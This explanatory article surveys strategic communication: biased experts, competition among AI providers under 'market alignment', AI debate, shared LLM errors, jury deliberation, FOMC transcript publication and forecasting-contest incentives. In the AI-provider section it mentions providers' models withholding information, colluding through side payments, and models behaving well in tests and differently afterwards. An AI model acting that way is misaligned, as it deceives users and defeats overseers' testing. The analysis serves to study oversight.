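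Suppose a naive decision maker chooses 0.5 unless someone proves what the state is. An expert who always wants the highest possible action then hides every state below 0.5, and the decision maker's average loss is 0.042. Adding a second expert with the same interest does not change this. If the second expert instead wanted the lowest possible action, that expert would prove every state below 0.5, and the decision maker would learn the truth without having to infer anything from an expert's silence.

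### Competition among AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a user who can consult AI models from several providers, none of which shares her goals exactly. Each provider first commits to a conversation rule, which determines how its model responds at every point in a conversation. The user observes these rules and then decides how to use the models. All the models have the same evidence about the state, and the user may have some of her own.

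The main condition, market alignment, concerns the providers as a group. Let u(a, y) be the user's utility from action a in state y, and U₁, …, U_k the utilities of the k providers. There must be non-negative weights w₁, …, w_k that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c

differs from u(a, y) by at most ε for every action and state. No single provider has to be close to the user, as long as some weighted average of them is.

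Collina and colleagues illustrate this with medical models sponsored by drug companies, and adding numbers to their example shows how the proof works. A doctor has to prescribe drug A or drug B. A is the right choice for 60% of patients, and the models can tell which patients these are. Each company gains 1 when the patient gets the right drug and another 2 when the patient gets the company's own drug. The doctor always prescribes one of the two drugs, so the companies' average utility is the doctor's plus 1, and the condition holds exactly.

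A company with no competitor would hide information. Company A would have its model give no advice, because the doctor would then always prescribe A. The company would get 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 on average, compared with 1 + 2 × 0.6 = 2.2 if its model always gave accurate advice. Company B would have its model recommend B for everyone who needs it and for two thirds of those who need A, which is just accurate enough for the doctor to follow the advice. In both cases she is right 60% of the time, no better than without advice. If each company behaved as though it had no competitor, consulting both models would not help her either.

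Now suppose that each company takes the other into account. Either company can make sure that the doctor learns the truth by having its own model report it. In equilibrium, company A must therefore get at least 2.2 and company B at least 1.8, or one of them would switch to honesty. Their combined payoff must then be at least 4. If the doctor is right with probability q, that payoff is 2q + 2, which is at least 4 only if q is 1, so the doctor is always right in every equilibrium.

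The general proof is the same sum with weights. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems, which differ in how the user behaves.

| What the user does | What else has to be true | Her utility in every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Consults all the models and uses their answers as well as possible | A single aligned model could lead her to her best action | At least what an aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |
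| Consults all the models, reports her own beliefs honestly and chooses better actions more often, but not always | Her evidence is worth less once she has the models' evidence, and the reverse | The best possible, minus 2ε and further errors |
| Tests all the models, then uses only the one that serves her best | Nothing | At least what an aligned model would give her, minus 2ε |

The further errors in the middle row shrink extremely slowly as conversations get longer and the user's choices get more precise. With two possible actions, perfect market alignment and utilities between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees a total loss below 0.3 only after more than 10²² rounds of conversation. Real conversations may do far better than this worst case, but the theorem does not show this. The version in which the user picks one model is the most practical, since it resembles how a firm tries several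 products and signs a contract for one.

### Does the condition hold?

Market alignment separates opposed experts from those who lean the same way. If two experts have biases of +b and −b, the average of their utilities is

−½(a − w − b)² − ½(a − w + b)² = −(a − w)² − b²,

which is the decision maker's utility minus a constant. The condition holds exactly, however large b is. If all the biases are positive, a weighted average of the experts' utilities contains the extra term 2B(a − w), where B is their weighted average bias. No non-negative weights can make B zero, and the smallest possible ε is twice the smallest bias. For a smallest bias of 0.08, the theorems then allow the user to lose 0.32 more than she would with an aligned model. This is no guarantee at all, because she would lose only 0.083 without any advice.

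The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the standard example, even a single biased expert would choose to commit to honesty before learning the state. Competition is useful when an expert would rather hide information even at that stage, as the drug companies would.

Collina and colleagues suggest that market alignment might also arise by accident. If developers all aim at the user's goals and miss in independent, random ways, the average of many models will be close to the target. The number of models that their formula requires is

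k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²),

where δ is the acceptable probability of failure. With ten actions, ten states, and ε and δ both at 0.05, this comes to 1,659 models. A few well-chosen weights can do better than a plain average, however, and the experiments test how much better.

In one experiment, a language model prompted to judge like an ordinary person scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset, and its scores stood in for the user's utility. The same model also scored the scenarios under 100 rewordings of the prompt, which stood in for imperfectly aligned AIs. The best weighted combination of the 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single one. A similar experiment used the MovieLens film ratings, with the average rating people gave each film as the target. The best weighted combination lowered the error by 71% to 75%, depending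 on whether the weights had to add up to 1. A plain average of the AIs' ratings did worse than the best single AI on the films, so the choice of weights matters.

The third dataset, OpinionQA, contains answers to American opinion surveys. Collina and colleagues compared the answers of nine language models with those of 50 randomly chosen respondents on each of four groups of topics. The best non-negative combination was consistently closer to the respondents than the best single model, and adding models generally reduced the error.

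These results make the condition plausible, but they test something weaker than the theorems require, because they measure average error and ε is the largest error over all actions and states. The 52% reduction in mean squared error is also only about a 31% reduction in root mean squared error. In the ETHICS test, one language model played both the user and all the AIs, which probably made the user easier to match than a real person would be.

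Collina and colleagues also computed equilibria of small games in which the user picks one of up to six providers. She always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, even in the worst equilibrium, and often better. In most cases, adding a second provider brought a significant gain.

### Debate between two AI systems

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI debate, a more direct contest in which two systems take turns arguing about a claim and a human picks the winner. Each system's only objective is to win. The hope, as Collina and colleagues put it, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

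Opposed interests alone cannot achieve this. Two debaters who want opposite verdicts regardless of the truth are like Krishna and Morgan's extremists, and a judge who cannot check anything they say learns nothing from them. Debate can work only if the judge can recognise a good refutation. In that respect, debaters are closer to Milgrom and Roberts's rivals, who have evidence, than to experts whose claims nobody can verify.

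In theoretical papers from 2024 and 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras study on which problems an honest debater with limited computation can win when the judge can consult human judgement only a limited number of times. One danger is that a dishonest debater makes an argument so convoluted that its honest opponent would take too long to find the flaw.

Many recent experiments called debates are really discussions, in which several language models look for the right answer together. These experiments still show whether exchanging arguments exposes mistakes. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) tested teams of models on logic puzzles about characters who lie or tell the truth. The models' reasoning ability and the diversity of the team mattered most, while the order of discussion made little difference. Pressure from the majority often stopped models from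 correcting an error.

### Mistakes that all the experts share

A second opinion helps little if both experts make the same mistakes. In *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026), three language models from different companies discussed 1,754 questions for two rounds and then voted. They split two to one on 39% of the questions, and the dissenter was right in a quarter of those splits.

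This last figure alone does not show that the models share errors, because three independent voters who were each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions would also produce it. Stronger evidence is that on 15.7% of all questions, neither the majority nor a dissenter had the right answer. If three models made independent errors and were each right 70% of the time, roughly the average here, they would all be wrong on only 3% of questions. Some of the overlap may come from the discussion itself, or from a few very hard questions.

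Shared mistakes are also a problem for the judge of a debate. When He and colleagues had another language model read the discussions and decide when to overrule the majority, the results got worse. A simple statistical classifier did better, and 81% of its decisions to overrule the majority were right. Its inputs included how often each model changed its answer and a language model's ratings of the arguments.

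Market alignment fails in the same way when models share a bias. If every provider's utility is the user's plus a common distortion and some random noise, averaging over more models removes the noise but not the distortion. This could easily happen if developers train on similar data or all profit from keeping users online longer. In the drug example, if company A owned both models, both could say nothing, and neither would gain by telling the truth. The number of providers is therefore a poor measure of safety, because the user needs at least one that gains when she learns what the others would like to hide.

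### Experts who work together

Even experts with opposed interests may gain from cooperating. *The Organization of Expertise in the Presence of Communication* (2009) describes the trade-off a decision maker faces when she chooses whether to let her experts talk to each other. Communication lets them combine what they know but also gives them a chance to collude.

Market alignment gives the user some protection against harmful agreements among providers. When it holds exactly, the weighted sum of the providers' payoffs equals the user's payoff plus a constant. Once she is getting the best possible result, any agreement that harms her lowers this sum, so it cannot benefit every provider with a positive weight.

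Side payments remove this protection. Suppose company A now gains 6 instead of 2 whenever the doctor prescribes its drug, while B still gains 2 from its own. The condition still holds, with weights of 1/4 for A and 3/4 for B. If both models are honest, A gets 4.6 and B gets 1.8. If both say nothing, the doctor always prescribes A, and the companies get 6.6 and 0.6. Company A gains 2 from silence and company B loses only 1.2, so A can pay B enough to keep quiet and leave both better off. The doctor is again right 60% of the time. A merger between the companies would have the same effect.

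### Providers that cannot commit

The theorems about AI providers also assume commitment. Collina and colleagues justify this by the way companies now release models. Training is expensive, and a model's parameters stay fixed once it is in use, so users can learn how it behaves.

The result depends heavily on this assumption. Experts with biases of +1 and −1 satisfy market alignment exactly, but they reveal nothing in Krishna and Morgan's model, where experts choose what to say after they learn the state. In the drug example, company A gains 2 from selling its own drug and only 1 from the right prescription, so it prefers that the doctor prescribe A even when it knows that the patient needs drug B. Company B has the opposite preference. If the models could adapt their advice to each case in their makers' interest, each would always recommend its maker's drug.

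Fixing a model's parameters does not fully provide the commitment that the theorems need, because the user must also know how the model will behave in the cases that matter to her. A model that behaved well in her tests and differently afterwards would break the guarantee. Collina and colleagues expect cheap talk to describe AI agents better as the agents keep more memory and change over time. They also note that their results assume providers reach an equilibrium, which is hard to compute even in simpler games, and that the user draws the right conclusions from what she hears.

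## Does discussion before a vote make members more honest?

Strategic jurors vote against their own signals because of what they infer about the other jurors' signals. Feddersen, who criticized unanimous verdicts using a model he developed with Pesendorfer, points out in Kellogg Insight's *Judging the Jury Vote* that the model leaves out deliberation. Discussion could remedy the problem, because jurors who had already shared all their signals would learn nothing new from a tie or a near-unanimous vote. But they may have reasons to lie in the discussion too.

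### One strict juror

Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds a straw poll to the jury model. Each juror reports "guilty" or "innocent", everyone sees the totals, and the jury then takes its binding vote. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005) summarise the result in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*. If jurors would always agree on the verdict after seeing their combined evidence, then under every voting rule it is an equilibrium for them to report honestly and vote correctly. If they know they would sometimes disagree, no voting rule can guarantee honest reports.

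Jurors can meet Coughlan's condition without being equally cautious. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and each of three jurors has a signal that is right 80% of the time. Two jurors want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 60%, while the third requires 90%.

| Signals of guilt | Probability of guilt | The two ordinary jurors want to | The strict juror wants to |
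|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.5% | convict | convict |
| 2 | 80% | convict | acquit |
| 1 | 20% | acquit | acquit |
| 0 | 1.5% | acquit | acquit |

If the third juror required 75% instead of 90%, she would agree with the others in every row, and all three could speak honestly. At 90%, she disagrees with them about the verdict when there are two signals of guilt, and that disagreement is enough to prevent a fully honest discussion.

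Under simple majority, only the strict juror has a reason to lie. Suppose her signal points to guilt and the others report honestly. Her report changes the verdict only if the others have one signal of each kind. In that case, an honest report leads them to convict, which she opposes, and a report of "innocent" leads them to acquit. So she always does at least as well by saying "innocent". Once the other two know this, they ignore her and convict only if both their own signals point to guilt. The jury then convicts 64% of guilty defendants and 4% of innocent ones, compared with 90% and 10% if everyone were honest.

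Requiring unanimity gives the strict juror a veto, so she no longer needs to lie, but the ordinary jurors now do. An ordinary juror with a signal of innocence wants to convict if the other two signals point to guilt. The strict juror will agree only if she believes that all three signals point to guilt, so the ordinary juror falsely reports a signal of guilt.

Richer evidence can make the condition less demanding. In *Consistency and Communication in Committees*, Deimen, Ketelaar and Le Quement let members consider how consistent their combined evidence is, and find that members can then share everything honestly even though they may still disagree afterwards.

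### Why it can help not to know the others' leanings

Austen-Smith and Feddersen show that jurors can be honest in discussion despite larger disagreements if they do not know each other's preferences. In their example, one type of juror wants to convict only if all three signals point to guilt, and the other type wants to convict if at least one does. Each juror knows only her own type.

Take a lenient juror with a signal of innocence, under simple majority. If the others report honestly, her report can change the verdict in two situations:

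- Both of the others are cautious and have signals of guilt. Saying "guilty" makes them convict, as she would like.
- Both of the others are lenient and have signals of innocence. Saying "guilty" makes them convict although all three signals point to innocence, which even a lenient juror opposes.

With signals that are right 80% of the time and equal chances of each type, the first situation has a probability of 4% and the second 13%. She should therefore tell the truth. More generally, let q be the probability that a juror is cautious and p the accuracy of signals. A lenient juror reports honestly if

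((1 − q)/q)² ≥ p(1 − p) / (p³ + (1 − p)³),

and the condition for a cautious juror has q/(1 − q) on the left instead. With p at 0.8, both conditions hold when q is between 36% and 64%. Outside that range, a juror of the rarer type can be fairly sure that the others are not like her, and she has a reason to mislead them.

Unanimity removes the risk that keeps the lenient juror honest, because she can still vote to acquit if her lie persuades two lenient colleagues to convict an apparently innocent defendant. Austen-Smith and Feddersen prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, fully honest discussion is an equilibrium under unanimity only if members are certain to agree once they have shared their evidence. In that case, it is also an equilibrium under every other threshold.

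Committees often ask members to declare their interests before a debate. In this model, such declarations can make the debate less honest, because members learn whom they have a reason to mislead.

The argument applies to claims that nobody can check. If jurors could prove their signals, a lenient juror with evidence of innocence could not claim to have evidence of guilt, and could only keep quiet. Under unanimity, cautious jurors have no reason to hide evidence of guilt, since they can block a conviction anyway, so the others can treat silence as a sign of innocence. Under simple majority, a silent juror might be hiding either kind of evidence, so unanimity has the advantage when signals can be proved.

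### Does the voting rule still matter?

In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) allow any form of communication before the vote, including private messages and several rounds of talk. They prove that every threshold short of unanimity then has the same set of equilibrium outcomes. Unanimity allows some of those outcomes and no others.

In the proof, the members settle on a decision during the discussion and then all vote for it. If the rule requires less than unanimity, no single member can change the result, so nobody gains by voting differently. A member's reasons to be honest in the discussion depend on how the group turns reports into a decision, and the group can do this the same way under any threshold.

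One of their examples has four jurors with signals that are right 75% of the time. Two want to convict if the probability of guilt is above 40%, and the other two if it is above 60%. Suppose first that they cannot talk and that conviction requires two votes. In one equilibrium, three jurors follow their signals and the fourth, who requires 60%, always votes to acquit, so the jury convicts if at least two of the three have signals of guilt. If conviction required three votes, the fourth juror would always have to vote to convict to produce the same verdicts. She would not do so when her own signal points to innocence, because her vote would then matter only if two of the four signals pointed to guilt. That makes guilt 50% likely, which is below the 60% she requires.

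With discussion, the three jurors can report their signals, and all four can then vote for the verdict that at least two of the reports support. This works with a threshold of two or three votes, because one juror who votes against the others cannot change the verdict. It fails under unanimity, because the fourth juror could block a conviction she disagrees with.

One objection is that the fourth juror sometimes votes for a verdict she thinks is wrong because her vote makes no difference. Gerardi and Yariv reply that the equivalence still holds if jurors can't use voting strategies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, as long as no juror wants the same verdict regardless of the evidence. A more serious limitation is that the theorem compares sets of possible outcomes, so two juries with different thresholds could still settle on different outcomes from the same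 set, and some of those outcomes are bad.

Experiments suggest that discussion makes the choice of voting rule matter less. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv (2011) varied both the voting rule (simple majority, two-thirds or unanimity) and whether group members had common or conflicting interests. Without discussion, the rules led to clearly different decisions, roughly as the theory predicts. When participants could talk freely, the differences shrank considerably and decisions improved under all the rules. Participants mostly revealed their signals, even when their interests conflicted. According to Han and colleagues, the outcomes with discussion resembled those of a single vote in which everyone follows their signal.

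People may therefore be more honest in discussion than Coughlan's result suggests when their interests differ, and slightly less honest than it allows when their interests coincide. Gerardi and Yariv report that participants in straw polls run by Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tended to reveal their signals, but not as fully as Coughlan's equilibrium predicts.

### Experts who want to look competent

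The jurors discussed so far care only about the verdict, but members of expert committees often also care about their reputations. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, show that this concern for reputation makes unconventional decisions more attractive and leads committees to present a united front.

In an earlier version of the paper, Visser and Swank (2005) analyse a committee of two that must approve or reject a project. Before the members receive any signals about it, the project looks slightly worse than doing nothing. A competent member's signal is always right, while an incompetent member's is no better than a coin toss, and members do not know which type they are. They should approve the project only if both signals are good. Outsiders see the decision but never learn whether it was right.

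Competent members always agree, so open disagreement proves that at least one member is incompetent. Both members therefore want to hide their disagreement, including the one who lost the argument. Frederick Schultz, a former vice-chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said, "We should argue in the Board meetings but close ranks in public."

The decision also affects the members' reputations. If the committee approves only when both signals are good, approval shows that the members agreed, while rejection may mean that they disagreed. Suppose outsiders initially think each member has a 50% chance of being competent. They raise this estimate to 60% after an approval and lower it to 45% after a rejection. To protect their reputations, members whose signals conflict may then approve a project they expect to fail.

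The members cannot approve the project every time their signals conflict, because approval would then no longer impress anyone. Suppose the project loses 0.1 on average when signals conflict, and each percentage point of reputation is worth 0.01 to a member. If members cannot misrepresent their signals to each other and approval requires both votes, the committee approves the project in about 13% of the cases where signals conflict.

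When members can misreport their signals, the one who cares most about reputation has the strongest reason to exaggerate the project's merits. Visser and Swank compare this with the Kennedy administration's decision to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. The CIA officials who had developed the plan described it too favorably, and other advisers kept their doubts to themselves. The comparison is suggestive, but the officials may have exaggerated because they wanted the invasion to go ahead rather than to protect their reputations.

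In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2025) tested the theory in a laboratory, with mixed results. Evaluators did give higher ratings to committees that took the risky decision. But committees whose pay depended on these ratings did not distort their decisions more than other committees did. In a 2018 version of the study, Renes and Visser also found only limited evidence that members consciously formed united fronts.

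### Reputation is different from bias

A biased member wants a particular decision whether or not anyone is watching, but if a member cares about reputation, the decision they want may depend on how much outsiders can see of what the committee does. In Visser and Swank's model, all members value the project itself in the same way.

If all members care equally about reputation, they agree on what to do with any set of signals, so they can be honest with each other under any voting rule. The committee may still approve bad projects, because discussion can remove members' uncertainty about each other's signals but cannot correct the distortion that comes from their shared concern for reputation.

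A group whose members care about their reputations can respond by changing what outsiders see. Levy (2007), in *Decision Making in Committees*, compares secret votes with open ones. When votes are secret, outsiders can judge members only by the group's decision, and Levy finds that members lean further towards the option the voting rule already favours. If a reform needs a supermajority, for example, they vote against it more often than they would in an open vote. Open votes remove this effect and make reforms more likely to pass. But secret votes can still lead to better decisions if the group chooses the right voting rule.

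When votes are open, members who are unsure of their own ability tend to conform, while those who know how able they are may take contrarian positions to look clever, as Levy's model predicts. Because members can respond in either way, it is hard to predict how openness will affect a real committee.

### What happened when the Federal Reserve published its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, provided an unusually good test. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and members believed the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, most members learned that typed transcripts of the meetings still existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones too, with a five-year delay. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland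 pronouncements".

Ellen Meade and David Stasavage (2008) found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman after the change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to measure what members talked about in the four years before and after the change. Meetings became more scripted, with less back-and-forth. In the discussion of interest-rate policy, the average member spoke 30% more words and cited 45% more numbers, but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions.

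Other things changed in those years too, including the economy and the way staff edited the transcripts. Hansen and colleagues therefore compared members who attended the same meetings but differed in their experience of monetary policy. Newer members have less established reputations, so publication should affect them more.

Each meeting had two main discussions. In the first, members presented analysis of the economy that they had prepared in advance. After publication, the newer members used more figures and covered a wider range of topics in this discussion, relative to their experienced colleagues. In the second, Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded. The newer members spoke up less often in this discussion, covered fewer topics and used less of the language associated with dissent. Publication seems to have made them both better prepared and more conformist.

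To find out which effect mattered more, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's choice of topics influenced what others discussed later. The newer members became more influential, especially over Greenspan, which suggests that their better preparation at least made up for their conformity. But influence over topics is only an indirect measure of useful information, and it does not show whether interest-rate decisions improved.

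Members might also have moved their real arguments to private conversations before the meeting. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007), in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world*, predict that expert committees will hold private pre-meetings if they have to publish transcripts. Greenspan did visit governors individually before meetings. However, Hansen and colleagues found stronger results when they looked only at regional bank presidents, who work in other cities and had fewer chances to talk privately with the chairman.

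Riboni, Ruge-Murcia and Tran (2025), in *Deliberation and Policy Outcomes*, find in the transcripts that members learn from one another during a meeting. But members can also have reasons to conform other than their reputation among outsiders. Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues (2025), in *How Monetary Policy Is Made*, studied transcripts of meetings from 1966 to 1990 and found that members who dissented had much less influence on policy in later meetings. A member who cared only about interest rates could therefore still have reason to save her dissent for the decisions that mattered most to her.

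## What do forecasters report when only the best are rewarded?

Outsiders who never learn whether a committee was right have to judge its members by appearances, but anyone can compare a forecast with what later happens. When each forecaster's pay depends on a suitable score, forecasters earn the most on average by reporting honestly. If only the top scorer wins a prize, they can often do better by misreporting their beliefs, even if they do not care how their forecasts are used.

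### A score that makes honesty pay

A proper scoring rule is a reward for probability forecasts that is highest on average when forecasters report their true beliefs. The best-known example is the quadratic rule, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. If a forecaster reports the probability y, and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, her score is

1 − (y − x)².

If she believes that the probability is p, her expected score is

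1 − p(1 − y)² − (1 − p)y² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (y − p)².

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero only when y equals p, so she does best by reporting honestly. Researchers often leave out the "1 −" and use the squared error itself, known as the Brier score, for which lower is better.

### What a single prize changes

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, where the one with the higher score wins. The first believes an event has a probability of 0.8, and the second believes 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a probability of 0.2. If she instead reports anything above 0.9, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has a probability of 0.8. Reporting 0.95 lowers her expected score only from 0.84 to 0.82 but makes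 her four times as likely to win.

The best forecaster may even have no chance of winning if she is honest. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (Frongillo, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the true probability is 0.5 and three people report 0.5, 0.9 and 0.1. One of the two extreme forecasters always wins.

*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) studies forecasters who care about both their scores and beating a rival. It shows that such forecasters should typically report probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Forecasters with accurate beliefs can therefore look overconfident, but a decision maker who knows their incentives can correct for the exaggeration.

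Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) prove in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that contests do not always make forecasters roughly honest, even with many events, contrary to what many people in the field assumed. A forecaster who is far ahead of her rivals gains by moving her reports towards theirs, because this makes them less likely to overtake her.

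For example, suppose she knows that one outcome has a probability of 0.7 in each of 21 independent events, while her rivals know nothing and always report 0.5. If she reports 0.7, she wins if the less likely outcome occurs at most eight times, which has an 85% chance. If she reports 0.6, she still wins if it occurs nine times, and her chance of winning rises to 93%. With ten times as many events, she would win 99.9% of the time by being honest, so hedging would still help her, but very little. Monroe and colleagues also show that two contestants stay roughly honest if both think they could win and are unsure enough about each other's reports and the outcomes.

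Short contests are more worrying. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) simulated a contest with five questions and 30 other contestants. A forecaster who knew the exact probabilities finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she reported them honestly and 17.3% of the time when she distorted two of her forecasts. The incentive to distort was much weaker in contests with more than about ten questions.

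Some contestants do think this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, to predict the results of the US college basketball tournament. He modelled the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then looked for "the submission with the highest chance of finishing with a prize". Witkowski and colleagues point out that such a contest distorts the forecasts and leads people to spend effort predicting their rivals.

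### Two opposite pulls on professional forecasters

Professional forecasters may want to win contests, but they also want clients to think they are well informed. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) show in *The strategy of professional forecasting* that these two motives push forecasts in opposite directions.

Suppose everyone expects the economy to grow by 2%. A forecaster has private evidence that points to 4% and is as reliable as the public information. Her honest forecast is the average, 3%.

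If her clients believe she is honest, they infer from a forecast of 3% that her evidence pointed to 4%, and they will later judge her by how close 4% was to actual growth. But she expects growth of 3%, so she would rather they thought her evidence had pointed to 3%. She therefore predicts 2.5%, as an honest forecaster would if her evidence pointed to 3%. Unlike committee members who hide a disagreement, she has this incentive even if she is the only forecaster.

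Clients who understand the forecaster's incentive will stop taking her exact numbers at face value. In the resulting equilibrium, she can credibly tell them whether her evidence points above or below the public expectation, but not how far. Her wish to look like a good forecaster therefore makes her forecasts less precise, although they no longer lean towards what everyone already expected.

In a contest, a forecaster has a reason to move away from the public expectation of 2%. Ottaviani and Sørensen consider a very large contest in which the forecasters who are exactly right share the prize. An honest forecast is the most likely to be right, but if growth turns out to be far from 2%, fewer rivals will have predicted it and each winner will get a larger share. In this example, the equilibrium forecast is 3.24%, because forecasters give their private evidence a weight of 62% instead of 50%.

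Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2012), in *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies*, combine the reputation and contest motives in one model. Forecasts are too cautious if reputation matters more, exaggerated if the contest matters more, and honest only if the two motives exactly cancel out.

Actual forecasts seem to fit the contest theory better. The size of an honest forecast does not help predict its error, but when forecasters exaggerate, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite research by Eric Zitzewitz and by Dan Bernhardt and colleagues that found a strong pattern of this kind. Forecasters who sincerely overrated their own evidence would produce the same pattern, however, so it does not prove that forecasters exaggerated strategically.

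Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes when the evidence is imperfect, so commentators are mistaken when they sometimes infer herding from growth forecasts that vary less than actual growth.

*Looking into Crystal Balls* (Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani) tested the reputational theory in a laboratory. As predicted, people reported more truthfully when the state was more uncertain beforehand and when evaluators assumed that reports were honest. People also behaved in two ways that the standard theory does not predict.

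Exaggeration can help a group that simply averages its forecasts. According to Witkowski and colleagues, Lichtendahl and colleagues showed in 2013 that, in a model with public and private information, the average of gamed forecasts is more accurate than the average of honest ones. To see why, suppose growth in the earlier example turns out to be 4%, and there are so many forecasters that the errors in their private evidence cancel out. The average honest forecast is only 3%, because everyone gives half the weight to the same public expectation of 2%. The average contest forecast is closer, at 3.24%.

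This is more an argument against simple averages than for contests. A decision maker who knew how the forecasts were formed could recover the 4% from either average. Witkowski and colleagues reply that better ways of combining forecasts, such as moving the average probability closer to 0 or 1, consistently outperform simple averages in practice and can use honest reports.

### Drawing lots for the prize

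Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the forecasts and outcomes alone determine the winner, no contest can always make honesty strictly better than every other report. With a single event and fixed rival reports, a forecaster's report can have only four results: she wins whatever happens, only if the event happens, only if it does not, or never. She has infinitely many possible reports, so many of them must give her the same chance of winning.

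A lottery avoids this problem, because even a small change in a report can change the chance of winning. Their mechanism for one event and n forecasters has four steps:

1. Give each forecaster a chance of 1/n.
2. Score each forecast with a proper scoring rule that gives scores between 0 and 1.
3. Take the difference between each forecaster's score and the average score of the others, divide it by n, and add the result to her chance.
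4. Draw the winner using these chances.

The forecasters' chances of winning always add up to 1. A forecaster cannot affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, which she does by reporting honestly. If each chance were instead proportional to the forecaster's score, forecasters would have a reason to shift their reports towards less likely outcomes, because each score would be divided by the total score, which depends on the outcome.

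In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, suppose the second forecaster is honest. If the first is honest too, they score 0.96 and 0.99 if the event happens, and 0.36 and 0.19 if it does not. The first forecaster's chance of winning the reward is one half plus half the difference between the scores, taken as the first score minus the second.

| First forecaster's report | Chance if the event happens | Chance if it does not | Expected chance |
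|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| 0.95 | 50.4% | 45.4% | 49.4% |

Forecasters no longer gain by exaggerating. But the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster, who wins only 50.5% of the time even if the true probability is exactly 0.8. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other contest between two forecasters on one event gives the better one a higher chance of winning while keeping honesty strictly the best strategy.

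With many events, the organiser can hold a lottery for each event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honesty is still the best strategy if forecasters believe the events are independent, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows. But with independent events like this one, the better of the two forecasters would need about 27,000 of them for a 95% chance of winning. If both were honest anyway, giving the prize to the highest total score would give the better forecaster the same chance with about 170 events.

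Frongillo and colleagues prove that the lotteries require a number of events proportional to n log n, where n is the number of forecasters. Even a perfect forecaster wins each lottery with a probability of at most 2/n, so with few events, one of her many weaker rivals may well win more of them by luck. If everyone reports honestly, choosing the forecaster with the highest score requires a number of events that grows only with log n.

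The 2017 Kaggle contest had 442 forecasters. Suppose the organisers wanted to be 95% sure of choosing someone whose accuracy was within 0.1 of the best on the quadratic scale. By Frongillo and colleagues' formulas, about 1,800 events are enough to guarantee this if everyone is honest and the highest score wins, but with the lotteries the guarantee requires 2.3 million. They count 2,278 events in the Kaggle contest, which is high because it includes every possible pairing of the 68 teams, while a knockout tournament among them has only 67 games.

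They therefore propose a compromise that uses Follow the Regularized Leader, a standard machine-learning method. It also chooses the winner at random, with better odds for forecasters with higher total scores, but no single forecast can change anyone's chances very much. Forecasters may still gain by misreporting their beliefs slightly, but never by more than a set distance. The number of events required again grows only with log n.

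Lotteries have another weakness when forecasters care more about prestige than the prize. Sempere and Lawsen point out that a forecaster who can advertise a high rank still has a reason to exaggerate, however the organisers award the prize money.

### Faults in real scoring systems

A platform can distort forecasts even without a prize if its scoring rule is not proper. Sempere and Lawsen found this fault in the 2021 rules of Good Judgment Open, a public platform whose top 2% of forecasters could become "superforecasters". The platform averaged each forecaster's squared error over the time a question was open. If the event happened early, the question closed early, so the first few days determined the whole score.

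Suppose there is a 10% chance that an event will happen within two weeks. If it doesn't, the question stays open for the rest of the year and resolves as "no". A forecaster reports y for the first two weeks and 0 afterwards. Her expected penalty is

0.1 × (1 − y)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × y².

The first two weeks count in full if the event happens, but only as 2/52 of the period if it does not. A forecaster who believes the event has a 10% chance therefore minimizes the expected penalty by reporting 74%. If the question runs for two years and the event could happen only on the first day, a forecaster who believes 1% should report about 88%.

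Sempere and Lawsen show that the platform's consensus probability that Thailand's prime minister would leave office looked too high at first, as this incentive would lead us to expect. They doubt that forecasters consciously exploited the rule, and a single question is weak evidence. The remedy is to weight each day by the question's planned length, as the forecasting platform Metaculus already did.

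The company behind Good Judgment Open said it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the US government tournament that made its method famous, but the other participants voted against a correction. The company's internal platform for superforecasters used a proper scoring rule.

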